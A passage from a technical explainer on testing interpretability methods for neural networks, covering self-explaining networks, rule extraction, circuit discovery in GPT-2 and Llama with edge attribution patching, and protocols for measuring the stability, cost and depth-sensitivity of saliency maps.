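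For tabular data, the concepts can be the input features. For images, the network learns a small number of concepts from which a decoder can reconstruct the image. The designers illustrate each concept with the training images that activate it most.

Without further restrictions, the coefficients could differ completely between neighbouring inputs, and the sum would be no easier to interpret than any other deep network. Training therefore includes a penalty:

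‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ·J_h(x)‖

J_h(x) contains the slopes of the concepts with respect to the input features, so the second term is the gradient that f would have if the coefficients were constant. By the product rule, the difference is Σ_i h_i(x)·∇θ_i(x), the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the coefficients. For example, if h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, then f(x) = x², which has slope 2x. Half of that slope comes from the changing coefficient, so the penalty is |x|.

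The penalty does not detect changes in the coefficients that cancel out in the output. Suppose two concepts both have the constant value 1, and their coefficients are 3 + 10x and 5 − 10x. The output is always 8 and the penalty is 0, yet moving x from 0 to 0.1 changes the coefficients from (3, 5) to (4, 4). Stability therefore still needs to be measured after training, even when the penalty is low.

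Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the stability of the coefficients with their Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts. A stronger penalty made the coefficients more stable on data about defendants and breast cancer. Self-explaining networks also gave substantially more stable explanations than LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods. This comparison is sound when the concepts are the input features, because all the ratios then have the same denominator. When the network learns its concepts, its ratio divides by a change in concepts while the other methods' ratios divide by a change in pixels, so the numbers are not comparable.

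The extra computation for a self-explaining network happens during training. Computing J_h requires a backward pass through the concept network for each concept, and the program must then differentiate the penalty to adjust the weights. The penalty may also reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting, so the number of errors rose by almost half. On some other datasets, the penalty improved accuracy.

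### What the concepts and coefficients hide

An explanation can change even when its coefficients stay the same, because the concept values can change. Suppose a tiny change to an image moves two concept values from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while both coefficients stay at 3. The output is 3 both times and the Lipschitz estimate for this pair of images is 0, the best possible value, but the whole contribution has moved from the first concept to the second. A large change in the concept values can even improve the estimate, because it increases the denominator.

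Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, searched for such changes. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits and let each pixel value change by up to 0.3. In one example, an altered 9 had nearly the same concept values as a 2, but the coefficients hardly changed and the network still predicted 9. Across the test set, altered images were closer in concept values to an image of another class than images of the same class normally are to each other.

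Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies digits by their distances to 15 learned prototypes. Its coefficients are constant, so its Lipschitz estimate is 0 for every input. Before the attack, the prototype closest to one image of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterward, the closest was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, though the network still predicted 2. The attack's pixel change of 0.3 is almost a third of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary noise would have this effect. But it does show that a tester should compare the contributions θ_i·h_i and divide by the change in the input.

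The explanation also covers very little of the network's depth. In the version for small colour photographs, five convolutional and three dense layers compute the coefficients, and the explanation describes only the multiplication and addition that follow. In the extreme case, a network has one concept that always equals 1 and a coefficient equal to f(x). If the output is 4, the explanation is that the coefficient is 4, which is true but uninformative. The penalty discourages this solution, but the formula still allows it.

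A built-in explanation of this kind normally passes a weight randomisation test, because random weights in the last layer of the coefficient network directly change the coefficients. Passing does not show how the deep layers produced the original values. To find out, a tester can make a gradient map for each concept and each coefficient. With five concepts and one class, this takes ten backward passes, and the maps need the same tests as any other post-hoc explanation. One clear advantage of self-explaining networks in testing is that setting θ_i to zero removes a concept from the sum without creating an unnatural image.

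### Rules and groups of hidden units

Rule extraction approximates a whole network with IF-THEN rules, such as "IF income is above 30,000 AND there are no missed payments THEN approve". Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXPLAIN*, start with rules that treat the network as a black box and then use its hidden layers to correct them:

1. Fit rules that predict the network's outputs from its inputs.
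2. Take one hidden layer and fit rules that predict, from its activations, where the first rules are wrong.
3. Rewrite the new rules in terms of the input features.
4. Keep a rewritten rule only if it raises the fidelity, meaning the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of layers. A network with 50 hidden layers needs 51 rounds of fitting, while the black-box version needs one. Once the rules are fitted, they explain any number of predictions without further passes through the network.

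In tests by Hemker and colleagues on five datasets, the extra rounds using the hidden layers raised fidelity by only 0 to 1.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on credit data, where the network was least accurate. The final rules contain only input features, so even the version that uses the hidden layers does not describe what any layer does.

Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline. In one of the breast cancer datasets, 8.7% of cases belong to the rarer class, so a rule that always gives the common diagnosis would be right for 91.3%. The extracted rules were right for 90.2% and agreed with the network on 89.6%, which is weak evidence that they capture what the network learned.

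Hemker and colleagues call their method stable because it returned identical rules with different random seeds. The network and data stayed the same, so the test measured consistency between runs. A small change to an input can still move a feature across a threshold and make a different rule apply.

Another approach explains a network through groups of hidden units. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed the contributions of hidden channels for 50,000 images with ten-step integrated gradients. This takes about 1.5 million units of computation, or just over four hours at 10 ms per unit. Training an autoencoder to find channels that act together took another 3 to 7 minutes per layer. The autoencoder reconstructed the contributions about equally well with different random seeds, but this does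 not show that it found the same groups each time.

### How researchers find a circuit

In a transformer, the parts of a circuit are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, which are small dense networks. Each part reads the running state and adds its result to that state, so later parts can receive information from every part in earlier layers. Each possible connection is an edge.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. With the layers numbered from b = 0 to 11, the heads in layer b can read from 1 + 13b sources: the input, plus 12 heads and one MLP block in each earlier layer. Each head reads these sources in three ways, as queries, keys and values, so the heads in a layer have 36 inputs in total. Summed over the 12 layers, this gives 31,320 edges into the heads. The MLP blocks add 1,014 edges and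 the final output adds 157.

A standard test behaviour is identifying the indirect object of a sentence. After "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Anna", which removes the reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". The search for the circuit then has six steps:

1. Collect many pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and choose a score M, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
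2. Run the network on both prompts of a pair and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give one edge the value it had in the corrupted run. The change in M is the score of that edge. Do this for every edge.
4. Average each edge's scores over all the pairs.
5. Keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring their signs, and drop any that lead nowhere.
6. Run the clean prompts with all other edges fixed at their corrupted values, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

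Step 3 takes by far the most computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces it with an estimate:

score ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean)·∂M/∂a

where a is the value that the edge carries. One backward pass provides the gradients for all the edges. The estimate is exact only if M changes in a straight line. Suppose M = ReLU(a − 1) and the swap lowers a from 3 to 0. M falls from 2 to 0, so the exact score is −2. The gradient at the clean value is 1, which gives an estimate of −3, while the gradient at the corrupted value would give 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path between the two values. The average is 2/3, and the score is correct at −2.

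The table compares the computation for 1,000 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 small.

| Scoring method | Passes per pair | Units in total | Time at 10 ms a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact swaps | 32,493 forward | 32.5 million | 3.8 days |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4,000 | 40 s |
| EAP-IG, 200 steps | About 200 forward, 200 backward | 600,000 | 1.7 hours |

According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computing the scores exactly takes two forward passes per edge for each example, or 65 million here. Saving the clean and corrupted runs halves this. A tester can also estimate all the scores first, then compute only the top ones exactly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) ends with a 58-edge circuit for the indirect object task. Checking that many edges exactly takes 60 forward passes per pair, or ten minutes for 1,000 pairs, not counting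 the computation needed to find the circuit.

### Measuring the overlap between circuits

A circuit describes a behaviour across many prompts, so the usual stability test changes the set of prompts instead of a single input. The tester then compares the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the same ratio as top-k overlap but computed on edges instead of features. If two circuits of 100 edges each share 60, they contain 140 different edges in total, and the index is 60/140, or 0.43. They would have to share at least 89 edges to reach 0.8.

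Two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small have an expected index of about 0.0015. An index of 0.43 is nearly 300 times that, but Mahale warns that exceeding chance means little in such a large graph.

The Jaccard index also falls when the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 50 edges that lies entirely inside one of 100 scores only 0.5, so *Circuit Condensation* also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger. With different random seeds, the typical Jaccard index on its four tasks was between 0.53 and 0.83, but containment was between 0.89 and 0.95, so the circuits differed mostly in how many edges they included.

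### The variance analysis of Méloux and colleagues

In a study first released in October 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and choosing a year later than one in the prompt. They used EAP-IG to find circuits and changed the prompts in three ways. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network make different predictions.

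| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement, 100 times | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

They tentatively suggest a minimum mean index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed resampling results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement reached that minimum. On indirect objects, GPT-2 small scored 0.67 and the Llama models scored 0.39 and 0.34.

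The three averages are not directly comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. The Llama circuits had errors of 74% to 80% on this task in the other two tests. Without it, the circuit error for new prompts is 0.16, almost the same as for paraphrases, and the Jaccard index is 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases.

The gap between resampling and new prompts is also puzzling, because in theory the average scores from two resamples should differ about as much as those from two new sets of the same size. But for the ordinary Llama model on the indirect-object task, the circuit error was 0.66 with resampling and 0.15 with new prompts. The two tests probably differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. This weakens the conclusion of Méloux and colleagues that changes of wording affect circuits less than sampling noise does.

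They also varied the method. For one Llama model, changing how EAP-IG averages the scores and replaces the activations reduced the index to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. When circuits are this small, a single edge can change the index considerably. For example, replacing one edge in a circuit of six lowers it from 1 to 0.71.

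Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for each edge in GPT-2 small by swapping its value, rather than estimating the effect from gradients. An edge's scores on different prompts still had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Some of the variation is therefore real, because the same edge matters more for some prompts than for others. With EAP, which does use gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

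Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, so it doesn't by itself make a circuit unstable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a typical error of 1.6%, which is small enough to separate an edge with an average of 1.00 from one with 0.80, but not from one with 0.99. Edges just above and below the cut-off therefore swap places from sample to sample. Consistent with this, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that the overlap between repeated runs on vision transformers rose steadily with the number of examples.

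*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) suggests another sign of noise, an edge whose score changes from positive to negative between samples. If the program saves each edge's score for each prompt, it can resample those scores to look for such edges without extra passes. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, the saved scores take up about 130 MB.

### Estimation error and mixed templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation to EAP-IG itself. The method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's value, as if the value changed at a constant rate. Their alternative, CEAP, uses conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change that happens at that step:

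EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0)·(1/K)·Σ_k g_k

CEAP: Σ_k g_k·(a_(k+1) − a_k)

Here g_k is the gradient at step k of K. In an example by Wu and colleagues, one edge's value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. The edge therefore raises the output by 2/3, which is the score CEAP gives it. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total rise of 5/3 and gets 1.11. A second edge raises the output by 1, and both methods give it a score of 1, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks the first edge above the second.

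To compare the methods, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, separately for each prompt template. Across four language models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG but were not consistently more faithful. Both methods used the same prompts, so the improvement in overlap comes from the estimator.

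With CEAP, circuits still vary between templates, which are sentence patterns such as "The teachers from the schools" and "The teachers like to read and". On subject-verb agreement, the templates formed two groups in GPT-2 small. Circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. In a set of small models for program code, the average overlap between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of all edges, so the overlap expected by chance was 0.03.

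Mixing such templates can make an average circuit unstable. Suppose edge A scores 1 on one template and 0 on another, and edge B scores the reverse. In a sample with 55 prompts of the first kind and 45 of the second, A ranks above B, and swapping the proportions swaps the ranking. The network uses a different circuit for each template, so neither ranking is a noisy estimate of a single underlying circuit. Finding and testing a circuit for each template avoids the problem, but Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can list every template for a task.

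They also looked at sparse models, which have very few non-zero weights and which other researchers had proposed as easier to interpret. Among otherwise similar models, the sparser ones had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between unrelated tasks. Ordinary dense models had about as much overlap between templates as the sparse ones. These results give little reason to expect that a sparse model will have a single circuit for each task.

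A third kind of variation comes from the formula for faithfulness, which divides the behaviour that the circuit preserves by the behaviour of the full network. If the full network's effect on one prompt is 1.0 and the circuit's is 0.8, the error is 0.2. If the effects on another prompt are 0.01 and 0.21, the difference is also 0.2, but dividing by 0.01 gives an error of 20. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. In this example, both sums are 1.01 and the error is 0, because the two differences cancel. The tester should also report the average absolute difference before division.

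### Different edges, same function

Two circuits can have low overlap and still work the same way. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" to the output, and either one is enough. A search that removes unnecessary edges may keep either head, so two searches can return circuits that share no edges but give the same answers. Scoring each edge by a separate swap would miss both heads, because changing either one alone has no effect.

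In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and should predict "D". They used ACDC, a method that removes edges one after another, to find 75 circuits in five models, using prompts with rare words, common words or a mix of both. The circuits worked about equally well on words of other frequencies, even though they looked specialised for word frequency. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

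Their tests suggest a procedure for any two circuits with low overlap:

1. Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.
2. Repeat the search several times, and test the edges that most runs have in common as a circuit of their own.
3. Swap internal activations between the two kinds of prompt, and check whether the answers stay correct.
4. Apply the same tests to a network known to use two different mechanisms, to confirm that they can detect a difference.

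For the last step, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests found the difference, but they could have missed specialisations in the copying task smaller than about 0.01 to 0.03 in accuracy. They also did not cover individual features within a head or block.

Testing a circuit also requires disabling every edge outside it. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing edges of any part that has a selected edge. In GPT-2 small, selecting one edge from the first MLP block would then keep all 408 of its outgoing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

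Circuits with low overlap sometimes behave differently. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for two prompts with different templates. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full network gave a plural verb 0.120 more probability than a singular one. The circuit found on that prompt gave the plural 0.072 more, but the circuit from the first prompt gave the singular 0.224 more. The second prompt's circuit mostly worked on the first prompt, with a probability difference of 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full network. Testing only one direction could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

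Mahale obtained the most extreme result by varying the method, trying 15,840 combinations of published settings for the indirect object task on GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04. Pairs of circuits agreed in their behaviour about 60% of the time, hardly more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

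Differences in circuit size explain part of the low overlap. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and another third had 5,000 or 10,000, so nearly a quarter of all pairs matched a small circuit with a large one and could not have an index above 0.002. A circuit of 10 edges may also fail at the task. The result is strong evidence that the settings matter, but it doesn't contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and changed only the words.

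### Checking what a circuit implies about depth

The edges of a circuit belong to particular layers, so a circuit also indicates where in the network a behaviour takes place. Mahale classified the circuits by the part of the network that dominated them, which was the early layers in 47.9%, the late layers in 43.6% and the middle layers in 8.5%. The dominant part differed between two circuits of the same size 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. A single circuit is therefore only modest evidence about which layers matter, and a tester should compare it with the effect of skipping each layer.

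Weight randomisation also needs adjusting, because a method that always keeps the 100 highest-scoring edges will return 100 edges even after random weights have destroyed the behaviour. Comparing those edges with the original ones reveals little, since there is no longer a behaviour for them to explain. A more informative test is to put the original circuit back into the trained network, randomise only the weights through which its deepest edges act, and check whether the behaviour disappears. If it remains, either those edges are unnecessary or another path has replaced them. Removing both paths together can show which.

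## Running the three tests together and reporting the result

A good result on one test can come from a weakness that only another test reveals. For example, a method may be very stable because it ignores the network's deepest layers. The tests for stability, cost and depth-sensitivity therefore need to use the same network, images and settings.

### A protocol for one network

1. Fix what all the methods explain: the output (for example, the logit of the class predicted for the unchanged image), the layer where the map starts, the treatment of colour channels and signs, and the scaling of the map.
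2. Choose each method's own settings, such as its number of noisy copies or its LRP rule, on a separate set of images. Don't change them afterwards.
3. Count the passes per map and time a few maps.
4. On the test images, compute one map with the trained network, one with a random last layer and one for a different class. For backward rules, also measure cosine similarity convergence.
5. On the same images, run the stability test. Give every method the same changed copies, and use only those that keep their prediction.
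6. Put control maps, which contain no explanation, through steps 4 and 5.
7. Report every result with an interval, next to the retention rate and all the settings.

The separate images in step 2 matter because settings can change a result more than the choice of method does. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which describes gradients and LRP as a game between two players, tried 2,021 settings on 50 images and tested the selected ones on 565 others. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, its own method had a max-sensitivity of 0.729 with the settings that located objects best and 0.166 with the default settings. Quoting the localisation of one version and the stability of the other would combine results that no single version achieves.

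The tester measures computing cost first because counting passes takes no computation and shows how many images the available computing power can handle. The depth tests come next because they need only two extra maps per image, while a stability test with ten changed copies needs ten. This order also lets the tester drop a method that fails the depth tests before running the stability test.

With ten changed copies, the protocol needs 13 maps per image. For 200 images at 10 ms per unit of computation, that takes 78 seconds with the gradient, 65 minutes with 50-copy SmoothGrad, 2.2 hours with 100-step integrated gradients and 36 hours with LIME. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues needed about 22 hours with five parallel jobs to compute a single stability measure for one slow method, with only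 ten changed copies per image.

### Choosing the number of images

A pilot on about 50 images gives the standard deviation s of a score between images. To estimate the average score to within ±t with 95% confidence, the full test needs

n = (1.96·s / t)²

images. A published interval can replace the pilot. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the gradient's max-sensitivity on ResNet-50 had a 95% interval from 1.365 to 1.535, based on 200 images. Half its width is 0.085, so s is 0.085·√200/1.96, or about 0.61. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take 578 images. SmoothGrad's scores varied much less between images (s = 0.13), so 25 images would give the same precision.

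To compare two methods, the tester should use the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on the same image. Integrated gradients had an s of 0.38. If its scores were unrelated to the gradient's, estimating the difference to within ±0.05 would take about 790 images. A correlation of 0.6 would reduce that to about 370. This reduction is the main reason to test all methods on the same images.

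An estimate of s from a pilot of 50 images is off by about 10%, which puts n off by about 20%, so it is sensible to round n up. If only 60% of images pass the filter by having enough copies that keep their prediction, the tester also has to divide n by 0.6.

When a score is averaged over changed copies of each image, adding images usually reduces the standard error more than adding copies. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 between images and 0.1 between copies of one image. With 200 images and 50 copies of each, the standard error is 0.028. With 1,000 images and ten copies of each, the total is still 10,000 copies, but the standard error falls to 0.013. When the score is a maximum over copies, the number of copies of each image must be the same for all methods.

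A bootstrap gives the final interval. The program draws as many images as the test contains, allowing repeats, and computes the average score. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. It should draw each image together with all its copies, because copies of the same image have similar scores. Treating 50 copies as 50 independent results can make the interval up to seven times too narrow. A report that compares many methods with the best one should also correct for the number of comparisons, since one comparison in 20 would otherwise look significant by chance.

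### Control maps

Stassin and colleagues added three control maps to a comparison of nine explanation methods: fresh random numbers, a fixed bright spot in the centre, and the output of a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. None of them uses the network, so they need no passes through it. The table shows the results a tester should expect.

| Control map | Stability test | Random last layer | Different class |
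|---|---|---|---|
| Constant map or fixed central spot | Perfectly stable | No change | No change |
| Fresh random noise | Unstable | Changes completely | Changes completely |
| Edge detector | Fairly stable, depending on the measure | No change | No change |

The results mostly matched these expectations. The central spot ranked best on max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity, and the random map did well when the researchers randomised the network's weights. The edge detector was the exception, ranking poorly on max-sensitivity but among the best on the local Lipschitz estimate. Stassin and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer max-sensitivity, but the two measures differ mainly in whether they divide by the change in the input. That division hardly affects the ranking if every method gets changes of the same size, so the edge detector's different ranks probably come from other settings,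 such as the type of noise or the scaling of the maps.

The rank correlation between a constant map and any other map is undefined. *Playing the Network Backward* sets it to 0, the value for unrelated maps. This was reasonable for LIME and KernelSHAP on ResNet-50, where the maps became constant only after randomisation. But a method that always returned a constant map would also get 0 and seem to depend strongly on the weights. The fixed central spot avoids this problem.

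The noise control shows the stability score that unrelated maps would get. *Playing the Network Backward* takes absolute scores, divides each map by its highest score, and then divides the distance between two maps by the length of the original map. For uniform noise between 0 and 1, the average squared difference between two maps is 1/6 and the average squared score is 1/3, so the result is √(1/6)/√(1/3), or 0.71. This is slightly better than the paper's figure for SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 (0.735) and about half its figure for the gradient (1.448).

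Uniform noise does so well because its scores are all positive. A fairer control shuffles the pixels of the method's own map, which keeps the same scores but destroys the pattern. If the maps for the changed copies are as far from the original map as the shuffled map is, the measure gives no evidence that the pattern is stable.

Methods that score patches need another control. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP's maps before and after full randomisation had a rank correlation of only 0.08, but *Playing the Network Backward* reported a correlation of 0.87 when it compared their edge directions. The patches follow outlines in the image, so those outlines appear in the map whatever the scores are. Giving random scores to the same patches would show how much similarity the outlines produce alone.

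### How the properties trade against one another

*Playing the Network Backward* measured all three properties for several methods on ViT-B/16. The rank correlation compares the absolute scores before and after randomising nearly all the layers.

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Rank correlation after randomisation | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.290 | −0.003 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.597 | 0.010 | 1.12 |
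| LRP, γ-rule with γ = 2 | 0.300 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with α = 2 | 0.166 | 0.454 | 0.10 |
| The same αβ-rule, averaged over 50 transformed images | 0.170 | – | 4.93 |

SmoothGrad with 50 copies took 56 times as long to compute as the gradient and had less than half the max-sensitivity. Averaging the αβ-rule over 50 transformed images took 49 times as long and made it no more stable by this measure. Averaging helps only if the single map is noisy, so a tester should try it on a few images before running it on all of them.

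The αβ-rule had the most stable single map in the table, but also kept the most structure after randomisation. Sixt and colleagues found that, on convolutional networks, this rule with α = 2 loses almost all information from the deeper layers. The rule's stability may therefore come partly from ignoring the weights. The γ-rule was also fairly stable but kept almost no rank structure, so stability doesn't have to come from ignoring the weights.

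The randomisation did not change the transformer's normalisation layers or its query, key and value weights, and it changed shallow and deep layers together. The table therefore gives reason to suspect that the αβ-rule is insensitive to depth, but settling the question requires randomising the last layer or comparing classes.

Raising γ involves a similar trade-off. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, prove that the total absolute relevance can grow in each layer by at most a factor of

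1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions in any active unit. If c is 0.8, the factor is 9 for γ = 0, 4.6 for γ = 0.25 and 2.3 for γ = 1. Over three such layers, the limits are 729, 95 and 13. A low limit rules out large positive and negative scores that cancel, which are a common source of noise. However, in tests by Maeß and colleagues on VGG-16, a high γ also made the maps for different classes more alike. Maps with γ = 0.005 were noisy but specific to the class, while maps with γ = 0.3 were smooth but much less specific. The γ-rule in the table above, with γ = 2, therefore needs the random-class test too.

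Coarse maps are also stable because they contain fewer scores. Grad-CAM, for example, scores a few dozen positions in one layer instead of every pixel, so a change confined to a few pixels often leaves the map almost the same. But the map doesn't show how the layers below turned pixels into activations. If a network recognises a wolf by a pattern in the snow, Grad-CAM may highlight the right area without showing which detail mattered.

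To check whether a method is stable only because its maps are coarse, a tester can average all the maps over squares of the same size before comparing them. *Playing the Network Backward* did this for a test of whether a map's peak lies on the object. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP led the γ-rule by 0.961 to 0.873 before averaging, but the γ-rule led by 0.968 to 0.903 after averaging over squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Averaging could also reverse the ranking in a stability comparison.

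### A worked comparison on ResNet-50

The next table combines the paper's stability and randomisation results on ResNet-50 with pass counts. Each stability figure comes from 200 images and 50 noisy copies of each, with every input value changed by at most 0.2. The last column assumes 10 ms per unit of computation.

| Method | Units per map | Max-sensitivity (95% interval) | Rank correlation after full randomisation | Maps per day |
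|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1.448 (1.365–1.535) | 0.148 | 2.9 million |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 150 | 0.735 (0.718–0.753) | 0.233 | 57,600 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 300 | 1.203 (1.152–1.257) | 0.277 | 28,800 |
| LRP, mainly the γ-rule with γ = 2 | 3 | 0.633 (0.601–0.666) | 0.254 | 2.9 million |
| Grad-CAM, last block | Just under 3 | 0.292 (0.274–0.312) | 0.020 | About 2.9 million |

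None of the stability intervals overlap, so the order is clear for this measure and these settings. The sizes of the gaps are less certain. The formula doesn't account for changes in the prediction, so some of the changes in the explanations may be justified. Part of SmoothGrad's figure may also come from its own random variation, which repeated runs on unchanged images would show.

The scaling also affects the gradient's average of 1.448. Two maps of equal length with no negative scores can be at most 1.41 times that length apart, so some maps must also have changed in length. Dividing by the highest pixel can cause this.

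All five methods depend on the trained weights to some extent. Noise alone can lower a correlation, so the gradient's lower correlation is not a reason to prefer it to SmoothGrad. The paper compares absolute scores, which makes integrated gradients look more similar to the original map than signed scores might. Like the ViT-B/16 figures, these figures don't isolate the deepest layers.

For someone choosing among the first three methods, the budget largely decides:

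- **3 units per map:** only the gradient is affordable. It answers questions about slopes, but its maps are too unstable to compare pixel by pixel between similar images.
- **150 units:** SmoothGrad is the best choice for stability, with about half the gradient's max-sensitivity.
- **300 units:** integrated gradients is worth choosing only if the scores have to add up to the change in output. Even then, 50 steps may be enough, because they gave a max-sensitivity of 1.207 instead of 1.203.

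A user who needs 10,000 maps in an hour has 0.36 seconds, or 36 units, per map, which is enough for SmoothGrad with 12 copies. The stability figure for 50 copies doesn't apply here, so the user would have to repeat the test with 12 copies.

The methods in the last two rows are a better use of computation if their limits are acceptable. Grad-CAM suits a user who only needs to know which region matters. The LRP map shows finer detail, and it was more stable than SmoothGrad with a fiftieth of the computation. But its rule favours positive contributions, so the choice should depend on the random-class test.

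*Playing the Network Backward* also measures changes in the backward pass itself. It treats a backward rule as sending particles from the output to the input along random routes, and compares the probabilities p and q of each route in two networks:

H = √(1 − Σ √(p·q))

H is 0 if every route has the same probability in both networks and 1 if the networks share no routes. If one network uses two routes equally and another uses them 90% and 10% of the time, H is 0.32. After ViT-B/16 was randomised, H for the αβ-rule was close to its value for two unrelated random networks, although the maps from before and after still had a rank correlation of 0.454. The routes had changed, but adding them up at each pixel hid much of the change. According to the paper, the map still fails the test, since the map is what the user sees.

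### When the measures disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard protocol and no agreement on which measures to use. Software makes many of them easy to compute. By their count, the toolkit Quantus offers 27 measures in six categories, but computing cost is not one of the categories. Two studies that use the same toolkit can still get different results because the user chooses the noise, the scaling and the number of copies.

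In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues built LATEC, the largest comparison of the measures themselves. The benchmark covers 17 methods, 20 measures and several kinds of network and data. Six of the measures concern stability. The table shows how these six rank four of the methods on images, with 1 as the most stable.

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input, output and representation stability | Mean rank |
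|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 |
| Gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 5.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.5 |

Integrated gradients is either the most stable method or one of the less stable ones, depending on the measure. This is probably because it multiplies by the input, which produces many scores near zero, and the relative measures divide by these scores. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT also multiply by the input or its difference from a reference, and they rank 14th and 13th respectively on all three relative measures.

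These three measures carry half the weight in the mean rank, although they rank the methods almost identically. If we count them as one measure, integrated gradients has a mean rank of 6.67 and the gradient 6.75, which reverses their order. Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity also overlap. In the tests by Stassin and colleagues, the two measures put at least 94% of all pairs of methods in the same order, so averaging them mostly counts one result twice.

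Klein and colleagues also tested whether the measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The stability measures did so in 40% of cases on average, but in only 11% for integrated gradients. For KernelSHAP they did so in every case, mostly because they consistently rated it unstable.

Measures that agree can still be wrong. The three measures of complexity agreed in every case, but Klein and colleagues doubt them because the measures treat each pixel separately, and so rate a compact Grad-CAM region as more complex than scattered dots.

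Faithfulness measures were even less reliable as a tiebreaker, because their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. When Stassin and colleagues switched between black, white and random replacement values, the rankings from some measures had a correlation below 0.2. No measure ranked all three control maps low on every network and dataset.

Results also conflict on whether smoothing improves stability. Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain from SmoothGrad, while *Playing the Network Backward* reports a max-sensitivity for SmoothGrad about half the gradient's. The two studies used different noise settings and different sets of measures, and either difference could explain the conflict. Anyone who plans to run 50 noisy copies of the input for each map should check the gain on their own network, using the measure that matters for their purpose.

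### Why a single score is a poor answer

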